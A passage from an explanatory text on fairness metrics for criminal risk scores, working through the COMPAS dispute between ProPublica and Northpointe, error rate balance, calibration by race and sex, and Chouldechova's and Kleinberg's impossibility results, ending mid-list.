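This was the *Science Advances* article that equivant accused of miscounting the inputs to its risk model. The company also suspected that the researchers had built and tested the two-feature model on the same data, which can make a model look better than it is. It further argued that equal accuracy counted in favour of COMPAS, since methods that pool many judgements are known to work well. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom worked for the administrative office of the US federal courts, argued along similar lines in a published rejoinder that the algorithm had beaten individual participants and was as good as a group of 20 of them.

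*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) weakens the objection about testing, at least for Broward County. The researchers repeated the experiment and also fitted their own model to 6,214 defendants, using the same facts that participants saw, then tested it on 1,000 others. It was 68% accurate, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 64% for participants who received feedback. These results do not show that such a model would work elsewhere. A model fitted to one county's records also has an advantage there over a commercial tool designed for many places.

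Lin and colleagues ran the experiment on four datasets, with 645 participants in all, and the algorithms were more accurate than untrained people on the other three. In one of these, participants again judged Broward defendants but predicted violent offences, which only 11% of the defendants went on to commit. COMPAS was 89% accurate, participants with feedback 83% and participants without feedback 60%. The researchers had told everyone the base rate, but participants without feedback still predicted far too many offences. Judges usually lack feedback too, as they seldom learn what happened to the people they released.

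Predicting that nobody would commit a violent offence would also have been about 89% accurate, so Lin and colleagues compared how well people and algorithms ranked defendants as well. For one set of probation records, they gave both a fuller description of each person, including employment and substance use. The half whom participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who later returned to custody, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. The half whom the researchers' own model ranked as riskiest contained 80%. The extra information improved the model's ranking but barely improved its accuracy, because nearly everyone's risk was below 50% and the best yes-or-no prediction was still "no". Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results, but that nobody was close to perfect in any of the analyses.

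More elaborate models have not done much better on the Broward data. In 2026, Kher and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 3,166 black and white defendants and tested them on 2,112 others. The models used seven facts about each defendant, including age, sex and prior offences, but not the COMPAS score. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was 67.1% accurate. A decision tree limited to three questions per defendant reached 67.0%, boosted trees 66.5% and a random forest 66.3%. The best model predicted correctly for about 15 more people in the test set than the worst.

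About 67% accuracy therefore seems close to the limit for predictions from these few facts, though not for predicting recidivism in general. Richer data about each person might raise accuracy, and so might a better record of who actually reoffended, since a model cannot learn to predict random errors in that record. But a deep network is unlikely to be much more accurate than a three-question decision tree when both use only these seven columns.

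Kher and colleagues also deliberately biased one model, and its results show how little overall accuracy reveals about fairness. They trained boosted trees, with race as an input, on records altered so that 40% of the white defendants who had reoffended were labeled as not having reoffended. Accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 64.1%, but the difference between the shares of black and white defendants whom the model flagged rose from 23 to 43 percentage points.

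### Finding groups that a model fails to serve

Comparing accuracy is most useful when a model may not work for some group. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% accurate for white men and 50% accurate for black women. If the two possible answers are equally common among the women, the model is no more accurate for them than a coin toss. No balance between false positives and false negatives would make it useful to them, so there is little need to decide which error is worse before calling the model a failure.

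The comparison is especially useful for small groups, because overall accuracy can hide a model's poor performance on them. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the test population and the model is 40 points less accurate for it than for everyone else. The group lowers overall accuracy by only 0.8 points. The group's accuracy minus overall accuracy is −39.2 points, almost the full difference, because the group contributes so little to the overall figure. The measure is easiest to interpret when both kinds of error do the same harm, as when a speech recognition system transcribes a word incorrectly.

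## Comparing false positive and false negative rates

A needless detention and a missed reoffender harm different people, so a test of a court's risk score should count these errors separately. ProPublica did this with the kind of table that Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army used in 2006 to test a version of the Level of Service Inventory on 532 men in a work-release programme. ProPublica reports that Whiteacre found the tool wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men and 25% of Hispanic men.

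### ProPublica's finding from the counts

The table gives both error rates by race, first for COMPAS's general recidivism score and then for its separate violent recidivism score. All the figures are based on ProPublica's counts and its cut-off of 5.

| Score and error | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, false positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) | +21.4 | 1.91 |
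| General, false negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) | −19.7 | 0.59 |
| Violent, false positive rate | 1,043 of 2,735 (38.1%) | 380 of 2,059 (18.5%) | +19.7 | 2.07 |
| Violent, false negative rate | 170 of 443 (38.4%) | 129 of 206 (62.6%) | −24.2 | 0.61 |

The differences in false positive and false negative rates run in opposite directions and largely cancel in the accuracy figures, but they are clear in the number of people flagged. COMPAS flagged 2,174 black defendants as higher risk, although only 1,901 reoffended. The excess, 273, equals the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives. COMPAS flagged 854 white defendants, although 966 reoffended, a shortfall of 112. ProPublica, in its response to Northpointe, wrote that COMPAS flagged 59% of black defendants when 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants when 39% reoffended.

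The same answer contains an error that shows how easy it is to confuse these rates. It states that 45% of black "higher risk defendants were misclassified", compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are the percentages of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS rated higher risk. Of the defendants rated higher risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the correct rate is higher for white defendants.

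### Error rate balance and equal opportunity

The condition that COMPAS failed has a formal definition. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls it error rate balance. Let *S* be the score and *c* the cut-off, so that a score above *c* counts as higher risk. Let *Y* be 1 for a person who reoffends and 0 for one who does not, and let *R* be the person's group, *b* or *w*. The score has error rate balance at *c* if two equations hold, where the upright bar means "given":

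Pr(*S* > *c* | *Y* = 0, *R* = *b*) = Pr(*S* > *c* | *Y* = 0, *R* = *w*)

Pr(*S* ≤ *c* | *Y* = 1, *R* = *b*) = Pr(*S* ≤ *c* | *Y* = 1, *R* = *w*)

The first equation requires equal false positive rates and the second requires equal false negative rates. ProPublica's test sets *c* at 4.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) arrived at the same condition in machine learning research and named it equalized odds. It requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the group, given the outcome. When the prediction and the outcome are both yes-or-no, this reduces to the two equations above. The definition also applies to scores, and a score that satisfies it has equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups at every cut-off.

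They also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the "advantaged" outcome. In lending, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one in every group. Defendants benefit from a low rating, and the advantaged outcome is not reoffending, so equal opportunity here means equal false positive rates. COMPAS did not meet this condition either.

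In their formula for equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues code the advantaged outcome as 1, but the Broward data use 1 for reoffending. An analyst who applies the formula without recoding the data will compare how often COMPAS detected reoffenders of each race, which tests the false negative rates instead of the false positive rates. Anyone who reports "equal opportunity" for a recidivism score should therefore say which equation they tested.

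Equal false positive rates protect people who would not reoffend from being wrongly flagged more often in one group than in another. When false negative rates differ, people who do reoffend are more likely to be treated leniently in one group than in the other, and the public is harmed by the crimes the tool did not predict.

Chouldechova uses a simplified sentencing rule to show how both rates could affect punishment. The court gives one fixed penalty to everyone rated high risk and a shorter fixed penalty to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the racial difference in average penalty then equals the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Among reoffenders, it equals that gap multiplied by the difference in false negative rates. With a 12-month gap and the Broward rates, black defendants who did not reoffend would receive penalties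 averaging 2.6 months longer than their white counterparts, and black reoffenders 2.4 months longer than white reoffenders. Judges do not follow scores this mechanically, so these are not estimates of real sentences.

A tool can satisfy both equations without predicting well, for example by flagging everyone or by tossing a coin for each person. A perfect predictor also satisfies both. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage over statistical parity, which requires a tool to flag the same proportion of every group.

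Hardt and colleagues also show how to impose either condition on a model without retraining it. In ProPublica's table, using only the low and higher-risk ratings, the most accurate way to equalise both error rates across the two races is to relabel a random 14.5% of the black defendants rated higher risk as low risk, and a random 19.4% of the white defendants rated low risk as higher risk. Both races would then have false positive and false negative rates of about 38%. Accuracy would fall from 63.8% to 61.6% for black defendants and from 67.0% to 61.6% for white defendants.

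A court would struggle to defend raising a defendant's risk rating at random. The full ten-point score allows more choice of cut-offs, and equal opportunity alone requires no randomization if each group can have its own cut-off. But two defendants with the same score can then receive different ratings because of their race.

### The effect of the cut-off

Northpointe complained that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as higher risk. A lower cut-off raises the rate for both races, but the dispute was about the gap between their rates. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high, the false positive rate was 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

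Critics of ProPublica obtained much the same result. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder published in the journal *Federal Probation* in September 2016, argued that a test of a three-band tool should try both ways of splitting the bands. They did so for 5,278 black and white defendants from ProPublica's smaller regression sample. Their counts give these rates:

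| Scores counted as high | False positives, black | False positives, white | False negatives, black | False negatives, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 42.3% | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.6% |
| 8 to 10 | 13.9% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 80.3% |

ProPublica described the disparity in false positives as "starker" at the higher cut-off. The ratio between the two rates does rise, from 1.9 to 2.9 in these figures, but the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9. The ratio compares the risk of being wrongly flagged for defendants of each race who did not reoffend, while the difference is a better guide to how many people the disparity affects.

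Flores and colleagues concluded that following recommended practice gives "a somewhat different pattern of results". The error rates differ between the two cut-offs, but at both, COMPAS flagged a larger share of black defendants than white defendants among those who did not reoffend, and missed a larger share of white defendants among those who did.

Chouldechova tested COMPAS on the 6,150 black and white defendants in ProPublica's table and found that it lacked error rate balance at every cut-off. She adds that a cut-off as high as 8 is hard to reconcile with evidence on how justice agencies weigh the two errors. Published estimates rate a missed reoffender as between 2.6 and more than 15 times as serious as a false alarm, yet at this cut-off COMPAS missed most reoffenders of both races.

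Flores and colleagues also objected to splitting the scores into two groups, since COMPAS gives a level of risk and does not predict whether a given person will reoffend. Chouldechova's work suggests that the split did not create the disparity. She modelled a second sentencing rule on Pennsylvania's guidelines, in which the penalty rises evenly with each point of the score, with no cut-off. Under this rule, Black defendants still received longer sentences on average than white defendants with the same reoffending outcome, except for the most serious charges, where she had few cases.

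Serious criminal records do not explain the whole gap either. Chouldechova compared defendants with similar numbers of prior offences, then repeated the comparison for only those charged with misdemeanours. The false positive rate was considerably higher for black defendants even among people with few prior offences.

### The regression behind "45 percent more likely"

ProPublica adjusted for more factors with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same. It modelled the odds of a medium or high score using race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Age had the largest effect, but ProPublica reported that black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

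That percentage comes from two numbers in the model, the constant (−1.526) and the coefficient for black defendants (0.477). The constant is the logarithm of the odds of a higher score for the baseline person, a white man aged 25 to 45 with no priors and a felony charge who did not reoffend. His odds are therefore 0.217, or a 17.9% chance. The coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, which is 1.61. Multiplying 0.217 by 1.61 gives odds of 0.350, or a 25.9% chance, for a black man who is otherwise the same. His chance of a higher score is 1.45 times that of the white man.

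The odds ratio is safer to quote than the 45% because it is the same for everyone in the model, while the 45% applies only at this baseline. For a man under 25 with three priors and a felony charge who did reoffend, the model gives a 78% chance of a higher score if he is white and 85% if he is black, a relative increase of only 9%. ProPublica ran a similar model for the violent recidivism score and reported that black defendants were 77% more likely to get a higher score. That figure also applies only at the baseline, where the chance rises from 9.6% to 17.0%. The odds ratio in that model is 1.93.

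Northpointe called these "reverse" regressions and said that ProPublica had specified them wrongly. Flores and colleagues explained that using recidivism to predict the score appears to confuse cause and effect, because COMPAS produces the score before any new offence. They also argued that a valid tool should produce higher average scores for black defendants, given their higher rate of recorded reoffending. In their view, the proper test is to predict recidivism from the score and then check whether adding race improves the prediction.

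In its technical reply, ProPublica said its model was meant to test whether race was related to the score with other factors held constant, not to predict who would reoffend. The gap remained after the model controlled for later recidivism. The model's descriptive purpose answers the complaint about timing, since a regression can describe a pattern whichever event came first. Controlling for recidivism also answers part of the second complaint.

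Controlling for whether people reoffended does not fully account for differences in risk, because reoffending is a crude guide to how risky a person was. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people. In group A, half the people have a 60% chance of reoffending, and in group B a quarter do. Everyone else has a 20% chance. A tool flags everyone with a 60% chance and no one else, regardless of group. Among people who do not reoffend, it flags 200 of 600 in group A and 100 of 700 in group B. Among people who do, it flags 300 of 400 in group A and 150 of 300 in group B. The odds of being flagged are three times as high in group A in both cases, so a regression that controls for reoffending will give an odds ratio of 3 even though the tool measured everyone's risk correctly.

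A positive coefficient for race therefore does not show on its own that COMPAS overstates black defendants' risk. ProPublica also controls for age, prior offences and the charge, which helps to the extent that these capture risk. But the company says that the score also reflects factors missing from the regression, such as criminal associates and drug involvement. The regression results cannot show whether those factors predict reoffending well or simply raise black defendants' scores.

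Chouldechova ran a similar regression for a narrower purpose, using only defendants who did not reoffend. The odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones before adjustment, and 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, priors and the charge. Differences in age and record explain part of the gap in false positive rates, but a large part remains. Her result describes who receives the false positives, and it holds whatever causes them.

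ProPublica's technical reply also contains a mistake about base rates. Northpointe had accused the reporters of ignoring them, and ProPublica responded by citing its likelihood ratios, 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. It took these to mean that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than black defendants with higher scores. But in its own table, 59% of the white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of the black defendants. A higher score raised the odds of reoffending more for white defendants, but their odds were lower to begin with.

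### Rates that a court cannot know in advance

Northpointe's main objection was that false positive and false negative rates group people by what they did later, which a judge at a bail hearing does not know. The company called these rates "model errors" and said they were "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". It preferred positive and negative predictive values, which group people by the rating the judge has.

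When COMPAS has rated a defendant higher risk, the useful figure for the judge is how often people with that rating reoffend. A fairness test evaluates COMPAS itself, so it can use outcomes that were unknown when defendants were rated. Similarly, doctors do not know whether a patient is ill when they order a test, but researchers can still measure how often the test misses the disease by checking patients whose diagnosis later became clear.

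A wrong high-risk rating harms a defendant who would not have reoffended, whether or not anyone in the courtroom could have recognised the mistake. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view, but "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased".

Hamilton (2019), in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that Northpointe did not apply its own objection consistently. It used the AUC, which is calculated from true and false positive rates at each cut-off, as evidence that COMPAS was equally accurate for both races. She did not find the term "model error" in the company's earlier public documents on COMPAS. In its 2017 guide for practitioners, the company cited similar error rates in a Californian county as "evidence of model error fairness". The company appears to have accepted error rates as a test of fairness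 when COMPAS passed it. It was still defending the tool in 2024, in a document that CUNY's *Case Study COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* assigns to students.

A better reason for caution is that false positive rates depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on how the tool treats its members, as the example of groups A and B shows. Hardt and colleagues also prove that no measure based only on predictions, outcomes and group membership can always distinguish a fair process from an unfair one. The unequal error rates show that black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend received false alarms more often than white defendants who did not reoffend. To find out why, an analyst needs information about the inputs and the people beyond the four counts.

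## Comparing what a score predicts for each group

Northpointe wanted to compare how often black and white defendants with the same rating went on to reoffend, instead of comparing error rates.

In the notation already used for error rate balance, Chouldechova defines predictive parity at a cut-off *c* as:

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *S* > *c*, *R* = *b*) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *S* > *c*, *R* = *w*)

This means the positive predictive value is the same in both groups. The equation covers only people above the cut-off, so a full comparison also needs each group's negative predictive value, which covers people below it.

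Calibration within groups treats each score separately. It requires, for every score *s*:

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *R* = *b*) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *R* = *w*)

This condition requires that black and white defendants with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffend at the same rate, but that rate does not have to be 70%. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have long used this condition and describe a test that meets it as free from predictive bias. The terminology is not settled. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that some writers use "predictive parity" to mean calibration, so it is worth checking which equation a study tested.

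The two conditions sound alike, but a calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Suppose a tool gives three scores to two groups of 1,000 people:

| Score | Reoffending rate in both groups | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 600 | 600 |
| Medium | 50% | 100 | 300 |
| High | 80% | 300 | 100 |

People with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, so the tool is calibrated. If a court counts medium and high scores as higher risk, it flags 400 people in each group. In group A, 290 of them reoffend (50 with medium scores and 240 with high ones), a positive predictive value of 72.5%. In group B, 230 reoffend (150 and 80), or 57.5%. The 15-point gap exists only because most flagged people in group A have high scores and most in group B have medium ones. If the court flagged only high scores, the positive predictive value would be 80% in both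 groups. A calibrated tool with only two scores cannot produce this gap, because everyone flagged would have the same score.

### Northpointe's figures

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica*, a summary of its July 2016 report, argues that ProPublica chose statistics that did not take account of the different base rates, and that the correct ones show no bias. The company's preferred statistics were the shares of each rating that turned out wrong, which it called "target population errors". ProPublica's counts give these values:

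| Rating and error | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, but did not reoffend | 805 of 2,174 (37.0%) | 349 of 854 (40.9%) | −3.8 |
| Low risk, but reoffended | 532 of 1,522 (35.0%) | 461 of 1,600 (28.8%) | +6.1 |

Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same rating, so a higher-risk rating was wrong slightly more often for white defendants and a low rating was wrong more often for black defendants. By this measure, COMPAS if anything rated black defendants too leniently, the opposite of what readers of *Machine Bias* would expect.

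Northpointe described the result as predictive parity. Neither definition includes a tolerance, so someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. A difference of 6 points is small beside the gaps of about 20 points in the error rates. But it means that black defendants rated low risk were 1.21 times as likely to reoffend as white defendants with the same rating, which might matter to a judge deciding whom to release. Barenstein's correction brings the two differences to about 6 and 5 points, so neither is negligible.

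Part of the gap among higher-risk defendants has the same cause as the gap in the made-up example. In the sample that Flores and colleagues used, 65.0% of higher-risk black defendants reoffended, compared with 59.5% of higher-risk white defendants. The rates were 56% and 53% in the medium band and 75% and 73% in the high band, differences of only 3 and 2 points. But 46% of the higher-risk black defendants were in the high band, compared with 32% of the higher-risk white defendants. If the black defendants had been split between the two bands in the same proportions as the white defendants, 62.3% of them would have reoffended, and the gap would have been about half as large.

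Whether a score satisfies predictive parity can depend on the cut-off. Chouldechova found that COMPAS satisfied it at ProPublica's cut-off and at higher ones, but not at lower ones. As the cut-off falls, more defendants are flagged, until everyone is and each group's positive predictive value equals its base rate. The base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so parity had to fail at some lower cut-off.

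Label bias could also account for these differences if the arrest records understate the risk that white defendants pose, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn they might. If a new offence by a white defendant was 18% less likely to reach the records than one by a black defendant, black and white defendants rated low risk would have the same true reoffending rate. For those rated higher risk, a 6% difference would be enough. If the difference in recording were larger, the gaps would reverse, and COMPAS would be too harsh on black defendants by Northpointe's own measure.

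### The labels on ProPublica's table

Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had presented one kind of error as the other in a small table in *Machine Bias*. The table's row labels seem to describe Northpointe's quantities, but its numbers are false positive and false negative rates.

| Row label in the article | Published figures | Figures for people with that rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend" | Black 44.9%, white 23.5% | Black 37.0%, white 40.9% |
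| "Labeled Lower Risk, Yet Did Re-Offend" | Black 28.0%, white 47.7% | Black 35.0%, white 28.8% |

The first row shows that 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend had been labeled higher risk. Many readers will take it to mean that 44.9% of the black defendants labeled higher risk did not reoffend. This misreading gives the wrong percentages and, in both rows, reverses which race had the larger share of wrong ratings among defendants with the same label.

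Angwin and colleagues wrote in the caption that black people were almost twice as likely as white people to be labeled higher risk but not reoffend. This wording is ambiguous about which defendants are being compared. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among all defendants, the share who were labeled higher risk and did not reoffend was about 1.5 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

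ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered the complaint with "Not so" and explained that the reporters had given true and false positive rates. The numbers are those rates, and the methods article names them correctly, but that does not justify the labels. Northpointe was right about the wording, though the disparity in error rates is real. A label such as "did not reoffend, but rated higher risk" would have described it accurately.

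### Calibration by race

Comparing defendants with the same score removes the effect of how each group's scores are distributed above and below the cut-off. Corbett-Davies and colleagues plotted the rearrest rate for any crime among Broward defendants at each COMPAS score. Of those who scored 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants were rearrested. They concluded that the scores were calibrated by race, and Chouldechova concluded that they were approximately calibrated.

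Flores and colleagues tested calibration with logistic regressions that predicted rearrest. When the model included only age, sex and race, the odds of rearrest were 1.45 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. When they added the COMPAS score, this ratio fell to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant. They then allowed the effect of each extra point to differ by race and found almost no difference. They concluded that a given score means roughly the same likelihood of recidivism for black and white defendants.

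These regressions also help in judging how close is close enough. Each extra point on the ten-point COMPAS scale multiplied the odds of rearrest by 1.30, so an odds ratio of 1.09 equals about a third of a point, which seems too little to affect many decisions. The comparison differs slightly from the one in the definition because the model adjusts for age and sex, which a judge who reads a score of 7 may not do.

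ProPublica had instead concluded from a related test, a survival analysis, that the score performed differently by race. White defendants in the high band were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as white defendants in the low band, compared with 2.99 times for black defendants. Flores and colleagues objected that this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, even with more than 10,000 defendants. According to the model's coefficients, black defendants reoffended at 1.32 times the rate of white defendants in the low band and 1.09 times in the high band. A high rating thus meant nearly the same for both races, but a low rating was weaker evidence that a black defendant would not reoffend. The counts behind Northpointe's reply show the same pattern.

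The case for calibration is weaker for the violent recidivism score. Flores and colleagues report these rates of rearrest for a violent offence:

| Risk band | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13% | 9% |
| Medium | 27% | 22% |
| High | 47% | 38% |

With the score added to the regression for violence, the odds ratio for black defendants was 1.24, again not statistically significant. Taken at face value, though, that difference in odds is as large as the one associated with about four-fifths of a point on the score's scale. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider arrests for serious crime less prone to label bias than arrests for minor offences, citing research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matched victims' reports of offenders' race. If they are right, unequal policing is less likely to explain these gaps than those in general recidivism.

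### Calibration by sex

The same COMPAS score corresponded to a lower risk of reoffending for women than for men. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Downey (2025) repeated the comparison with simpler methods and found the same pattern. Police charged 51% of the women and 64% of the men classified as high risk with another crime. Among defendants classified as low risk, 76% of the women and 67% of the men had no new charge. At every score, women were substantially less likely than men to face a new charge.

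These results roughly reverse the pattern for race, where error rates differed and predictive values were similar. Downey found that error rates were about the same for women and men, although 36% of women and 47% of men had a new charge. An analyst who compared only error rates would conclude that COMPAS treated the sexes alike and would miss the clear disadvantage for women in the predictive values.

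In the regression by Flores and colleagues, a woman's odds of rearrest were 0.61 times those of a man with the same score, age and race, a difference equivalent to nearly two points on the scale. A woman with a score of 7 was therefore about as likely to be rearrested as a similar man with a score of 5. A judge who interprets a woman's score the same way as a man's will overestimate her risk and may detain her unnecessarily.

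Chouldechova cites early findings that the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which the US federal courts use to plan supervision, was calibrated by race but not by sex. Hamilton's results for Hispanic defendants show that COMPAS was not calibrated for every ethnic group either. A score that is calibrated for one pair of groups may therefore not be calibrated for another.

A simple fix for this failure is to let the tool take sex into account. Northpointe sold a version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) report in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions adopted sex-specific tools for this reason. They use the example to argue against anti-classification, the principle that an algorithm should ignore protected traits, because ignoring sex leaves women with scores that exaggerate their risk.

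### How a calibrated score can discriminate

A dishonest designer could also exploit a weakness in calibration. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a decision maker who wants to release every white defendant, however risky, without appearing to discriminate. The official rule is to detain anyone with at least a 30% chance of reoffending, whatever their race. In both groups, 20% of defendants reoffend. The decision maker uses prior arrests and other information to sort black defendants into bands of 10%, 20% and 40% risk, but ignores all such information about white defendants and rates them all at 20%.

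With 1,000 defendants in each group, the result could look like this:

| Estimated risk | Black defendants | Of whom reoffend | White defendants | Of whom reoffend | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 0 | – | Release |
| 20% | 250 | 50 | 1,000 | 200 | Release |
| 40% | 250 | 100 | 0 | – | Detain |

The court detains 250 black defendants and no white ones. Yet the scores pass the calibration test, because the only score that both groups receive is 20%, and 20% of the people who receive it reoffend in each group. Predictive parity can't be tested, because no white defendant is above the cut-off. The white group probably contains people as dangerous as the black defendants in the top band, but the scores don't distinguish them from the rest of the group.

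A designer can do the same thing less obviously. Corbett-Davies and colleagues start with accurate risk estimates, add random noise to the favoured group's estimates, and then fit a new model that predicts outcomes from the noisy values. The noise destroys information, so the new predictions cluster around the group's average. They are still calibrated, but nobody in the group is above the cut-off any longer.

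Coarse scores help or harm a group depending on which side of the cut-off its average falls. In the bail example, white defendants' average is on the lenient side, so ignoring information protects them. Ignoring information harmed minorities under redlining, a now-illegal practice in which American lenders judged applicants by neighbourhood in order to refuse loans to minority applicants who could have repaid them.

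Suppose a bank refuses anyone with more than a 10% risk of default. In one largely minority neighbourhood, half of the applicants have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk. The bank could tell them apart by their incomes and credit histories, but if it considers only the neighbourhood, it gives everyone a risk of 20% and refuses them all, including the half who meet its standard. Its scores are still calibrated by race as long as minority and majority applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that calibration is generally desirable but only weakly guarantees fair treatment.

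The trick does affect other measures. In the bail example, the false positive rate is 19% for black defendants and zero for white defendants. The AUC is 0.70 for black defendants and 0.50 for white defendants, who cannot be ranked because they all have the same score. But neither result would prove discrimination, because one cannot tell from scores and outcomes alone whether a designer threw information away or never had any that was useful for that group.

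Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organisation had deliberately ignored information when it built a risk score, and the similar AUCs for black and white defendants in Broward County make a crude version of this practice unlikely there. But a designer can produce the same effect by carelessly leaving out facts that would distinguish members of one group from one another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues fitted their own model of violent recidivism to the Broward data, without using race, and raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.75, though part of that gain may come from fitting to local records.

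## Checking which criteria can be met together

Chouldechova proved that if a tool has the same positive predictive value for two groups with different base rates, it cannot in general also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for them. ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's can therefore both be true. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic on the two-by-two table.

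### An identity from the four counts

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. The group contains *N* × *p* reoffenders, and the tool flags all of them except the false negatives:

true positives = *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR)

The other *N* × (1 − *p*) people do not reoffend, and the tool flags some of them by mistake:

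false positives = *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR

Among the people flagged, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives. Dividing the false positives by the true positives must therefore give (1 − PPV) / PPV. The *N* cancels, and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The identity holds for any group, tool and cut-off, because it only rearranges the counts. For black defendants in ProPublica's table, it gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 44.8%, which matches the false positive rate calculated earlier.

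The base rates in that table are 51.4% for black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants. If COMPAS had a positive predictive value of 0.61 and a false negative rate of 37.4% for both races, its false positive rate would have to be about 42% for black defendants (1.06 × 0.64 × 0.626) and about 26% for white defendants (0.65 × 0.64 × 0.626). The different base rates alone would produce this gap of 16 percentage points. The actual gap is 21 points, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

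If both races instead had the overall error rates, 32.35% for false positives and 37.4% for false negatives, the positive predictive value would be about 67% for black defendants and 56% for white defendants. Among those rated low risk, 37% of black defendants and 26% of white defendants would reoffend. ProPublica's complaint would disappear, but Northpointe could fairly object that the same rating implied a different chance of reoffending for each race.

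Once we know how many people in a group reoffended, the two row totals of its table are fixed, and the tool can change only how many people it flags in each row. Giving black defendants the same error rates as white defendants sets both of those numbers, and therefore their predictive value. If the base rates differ, that value will match the white one only if the tool has no false positives. A tool that flagged only people certain to reoffend would have a predictive value of 100% for both races, and it could miss the same share of reoffenders in each. Low ratings would still mean different things, because a larger share of low-rated people would reoffend in the group with the higher base rate.

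Chouldechova describes three ways to tune a tool, each keeping two of the rates equal and letting the third differ. The table shows the results of each for Broward County if only black defendants' ratings change.

| Rates made equal to white defendants' | Remaining rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and false positive rate | False negative rate | 68% | 48% |
| PPV and false negative rate | False positive rate | 38% | 23% |
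| Both error rates | PPV | 70% | 59% |

In the first row, COMPAS would miss so many black reoffenders that its accuracy for black defendants would fall from 64% to 54%. It would also reverse the present gap in false negative rates, making black reoffenders more likely than white ones to get a low rating. The third row is better in this respect, but random relabeling alone can't produce those exact rates. Hardt and colleagues' random relabeling, which does equalise both error rates, would leave predictive values of 63% for black defendants and 51% for white defendants, a gap of 12 points instead of 4.

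### Equal accuracy against equal error rates

Equal accuracy does not fit easily with error rate balance either. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, treat this as another version of the impossibility result, using the formula that makes accuracy a weighted average of success on the two rows. If two groups share the same error rates, subtracting one group's accuracy from the other's leaves:

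difference in accuracy = difference in base rates × (FPR − FNR)

The difference in accuracy is zero only if the base rates are equal or the false positive rate equals the false negative rate. If both races had the overall Broward error rates, the difference would be 12.1% of about −5 points, making COMPAS 0.6 points less accurate for black defendants, which few people would worry about. But a stricter cut-off can make the conflict serious. If the false positive rate were 10% and the false negative rate 70% for both races, accuracy would be 7.2 points lower for black defendants, because more of them reoffend and the tool would misclassify most reoffenders. The random relabeling avoids the problem only because its false positive and false negative rates happen to be almost equal.

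### The theorem for scores

A court often sees a score with many levels, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for that case. They treat a score as a probability and ask it to meet three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
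- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

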